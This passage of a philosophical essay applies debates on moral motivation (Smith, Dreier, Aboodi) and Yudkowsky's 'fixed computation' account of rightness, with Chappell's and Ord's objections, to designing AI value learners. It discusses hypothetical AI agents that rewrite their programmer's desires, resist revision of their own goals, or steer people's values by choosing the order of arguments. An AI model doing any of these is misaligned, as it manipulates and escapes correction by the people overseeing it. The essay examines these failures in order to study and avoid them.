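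Smith rejects the second explanation because it would make all their other concerns derivative. They would care about honesty or their friends' welfare only because it is right to do so. Good people care about these things directly, he argues, and caring only about rightness is "a fetish or moral vice". He compares it to a case from Bernard Williams, in which a man considers, before acting, whether morality permits him to save his wife ahead of a stranger. Williams says this man has one thought too many.

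Smith calls the standing desire de dicto, but it isn't de dicto in the sense that the quarry agent's goal is. Someone who wants to do whatever is right doesn't normally think they could achieve this by changing what they will call "right".

Nobody will mind if an agent's interest in nephrite is derivative. But if an AI looks after patients because it is 95% sure that this is what its designers meant, the patients might reasonably prefer a carer who cared about them.

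One reply is that the standing desire explains what Smith set out to explain. If the jade collector cared directly and only about nephrite, discovering that its goal was about jadeite would give it no reason to switch, and it would be like the present-test agent that goes on making zirconia. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir added in 1999 that the desire to be moral can lead a person to start caring about something for its own sake, so their other concerns needn't be derivative. James Dreier suggested in 2000 that this desire might be a second-order one, a desire to care directly about whatever is right.

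Hallvard Lillehammer replied in 1997 that a concern for rightness can be admirable when direct concern fails, for example in someone who stays faithful after the affection has gone out of a marriage. Others have defended it for people who are unsure what is right. In 2014, Brian Weatherson had used Smith's argument against moral hedging, in which people weigh several moral views by how likely each is to be true, which is very close to what Dewey's formula does. Ron Aboodi replied in 2017 that when someone has good reason to doubt their basic values and a lot depends on the answer, the most virtuous response may be to investigate what is right, which requires a concern for rightness as such.

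I. J. Good's point about information supports Aboodi here. An agent that wants whatever the designers meant gains 2.2 points by reading their notes, while an agent that wants only nephrite gains nothing from them.

The fetishism argument still identifies a drawback. If no evidence could change the AI's certainty that it should look after its patients, it would behave just like an AI that cared about them directly. But if evidence can change its mind, a clever but mistaken argument could end its concern for them. A direct concern would resist that argument, but it would also resist a sound argument for changing course. Dreier's model might combine the advantages of both, but an artificial agent built on it could have conflicting motives. If it scores plans by its present direct concerns, it has a reason to prevent their revision, and its desire to care about the right things has to be strong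 enough to outweigh that reason.

### Right as a fixed question

Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of morality keeps the target fixed by making it a question that people are already asking. His 2008 essay *Morality as Fixed Computation* begins with an AI built to do what its programmer wants. If the programmer weakly wants X and there are 20 units of X, the AI scores 20. If the programmer strongly wants Y and there are 30 units of Y, it scores 60. So if X is hard to get, the AI will alter the programmer to want Y strongly and then make a lot of Y, which might be iron atoms. This is the gravel plan applied to somebody else's mind. Yudkowsky adds that forbidding the AI to modify the programmer wouldn't work, because even talking to people modifies them.

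Yudkowsky compares two calculators. When someone enters 2 + 3, one is designed to find the sum of 2 and 3. The other is designed to find what it will itself display, so whatever it displays will be correct. Yudkowsky thinks that people are like the first. We ask what will save our friends from harm, how everyone could have more fun, and a great many other things, rather than what we will end up wanting. "Right" names the answer to all of that taken as one long question.

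The first calculator may still be unable to print its own question, because the question is in circuits it can't inspect. Like Dewey's agent, it could then be unsure what its goal is even though the goal is fixed. If it wanted to build a helper, the helper would have to work out the question from the circuits and answer it, rather than just try to match whatever the calculator displays.

One reader objected that people do change their desires to make them easier to satisfy. Some study ascetic philosophies, and many would take a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another reader replied that such people change only what they want as a means to something else, not what they value for its own sake. That seems right about the juice, at least if they drink it for their health.

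The philosopher Richard Chappell proposed a reading of Yudkowsky's view in terms of rigid designation. On this reading, "right" means roughly "promotes X, Y and Z", such as friendship and happiness, because these are what the speaker values, or would value under suitable idealisation. In Kaplan's notation, "right" works like dthat [what I value]. The speaker's desires fix what the word refers to but are not part of its meaning. Murder would therefore still be wrong even if the speaker came to desire it, and giving people desires that are easy to satisfy would not by itself make the world better.

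Chappell thinks this view is clever but not good enough. On this view, a version of Chappell who wanted to kill people would be telling the truth when he said "murder is right", because he would be speaking a slightly different language, and the two of them wouldn't really disagree. But Chappell thinks people can disagree about what is right even if no argument or information would ever bring them together, as two people with immovable views on abortion might. He also objects that people would be able to know without investigation that their own basic values were right. Defenders reply that people can be mistaken about what they value most deeply, and that such mistakes may explain much apparent disagreement.

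The consequence Chappell dislikes seems correct for the diamond agents. If one agent learned its concept from diamonds and another from gravel, they can fight over a truck without disagreeing about anything. That consequence is harder to accept for people, who think they are arguing about the same thing.

Yudkowsky didn't accept the label. In a later essay he imagined three people who find a pie. One wants all of it, one thinks equal shares are fair, and one thinks fairness should take account of everyone's ideas of fairness. Yudkowsky thinks equal shares are fair, but not because the sound "fair" has a built-in power to refer to equal division. In his view, someone who uses the word for another idea makes no mistake. He cares about the idea and not the word, so rigid designation looked to him like an unnecessary step.

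Several readers replied that Yudkowsky had misunderstood rigidity, which concerns how one speaker uses a word across possible worlds. Other speakers can use the same sound differently, so his remarks about the pie are compatible with Chappell's reading. Yudkowsky responded that he hadn't been trying to talk about language or human desires. The dispute seems largely about how to describe the view, because on both accounts what is right stays the same when people's desires change. Chappell's objections apply under either description.

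Both accounts also leave open how to get from a person's present values to the fixed question. In the discussion of the 2008 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord asked Yudkowsky whether someone whose preferences change meant something different by "right" before the change, or was wrong at one of the two times. Ord gave the example of Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky answered that Mary's question includes her responsiveness to those arguments as well as her present values, so her idea of what she should do probably extends to everyone's pleasure. A change in values is progress if it comes from learning a fact or hearing a good argument, but not if it comes from a drug.

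Ord then asked about a series of changes in which each stage approves of the next, but the first would not approve of the last. Yudkowsky thought this was progress too, and said that the ancient Greeks might be horrified by parts of our civilisation. But he accepted that people might end up with different values if they heard the same arguments in a different order. In that case, an AI that chose the order could choose the result, just as the child chose a career by choosing a parent.

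His main idea for dealing with this was to consider all the orders together and see how far the results agree. That would make the learning uninfluenceable, as long as the agent's actions don't affect which orders it considers or how it weights them. It wouldn't guarantee a single answer, though. If half the orders lead the jade collector's designers to jadeite and half to nephrite, the agent has nothing more to find out. Its mixture stays at 50-50, and it collects only nephrite, because nephrite is quicker to find.
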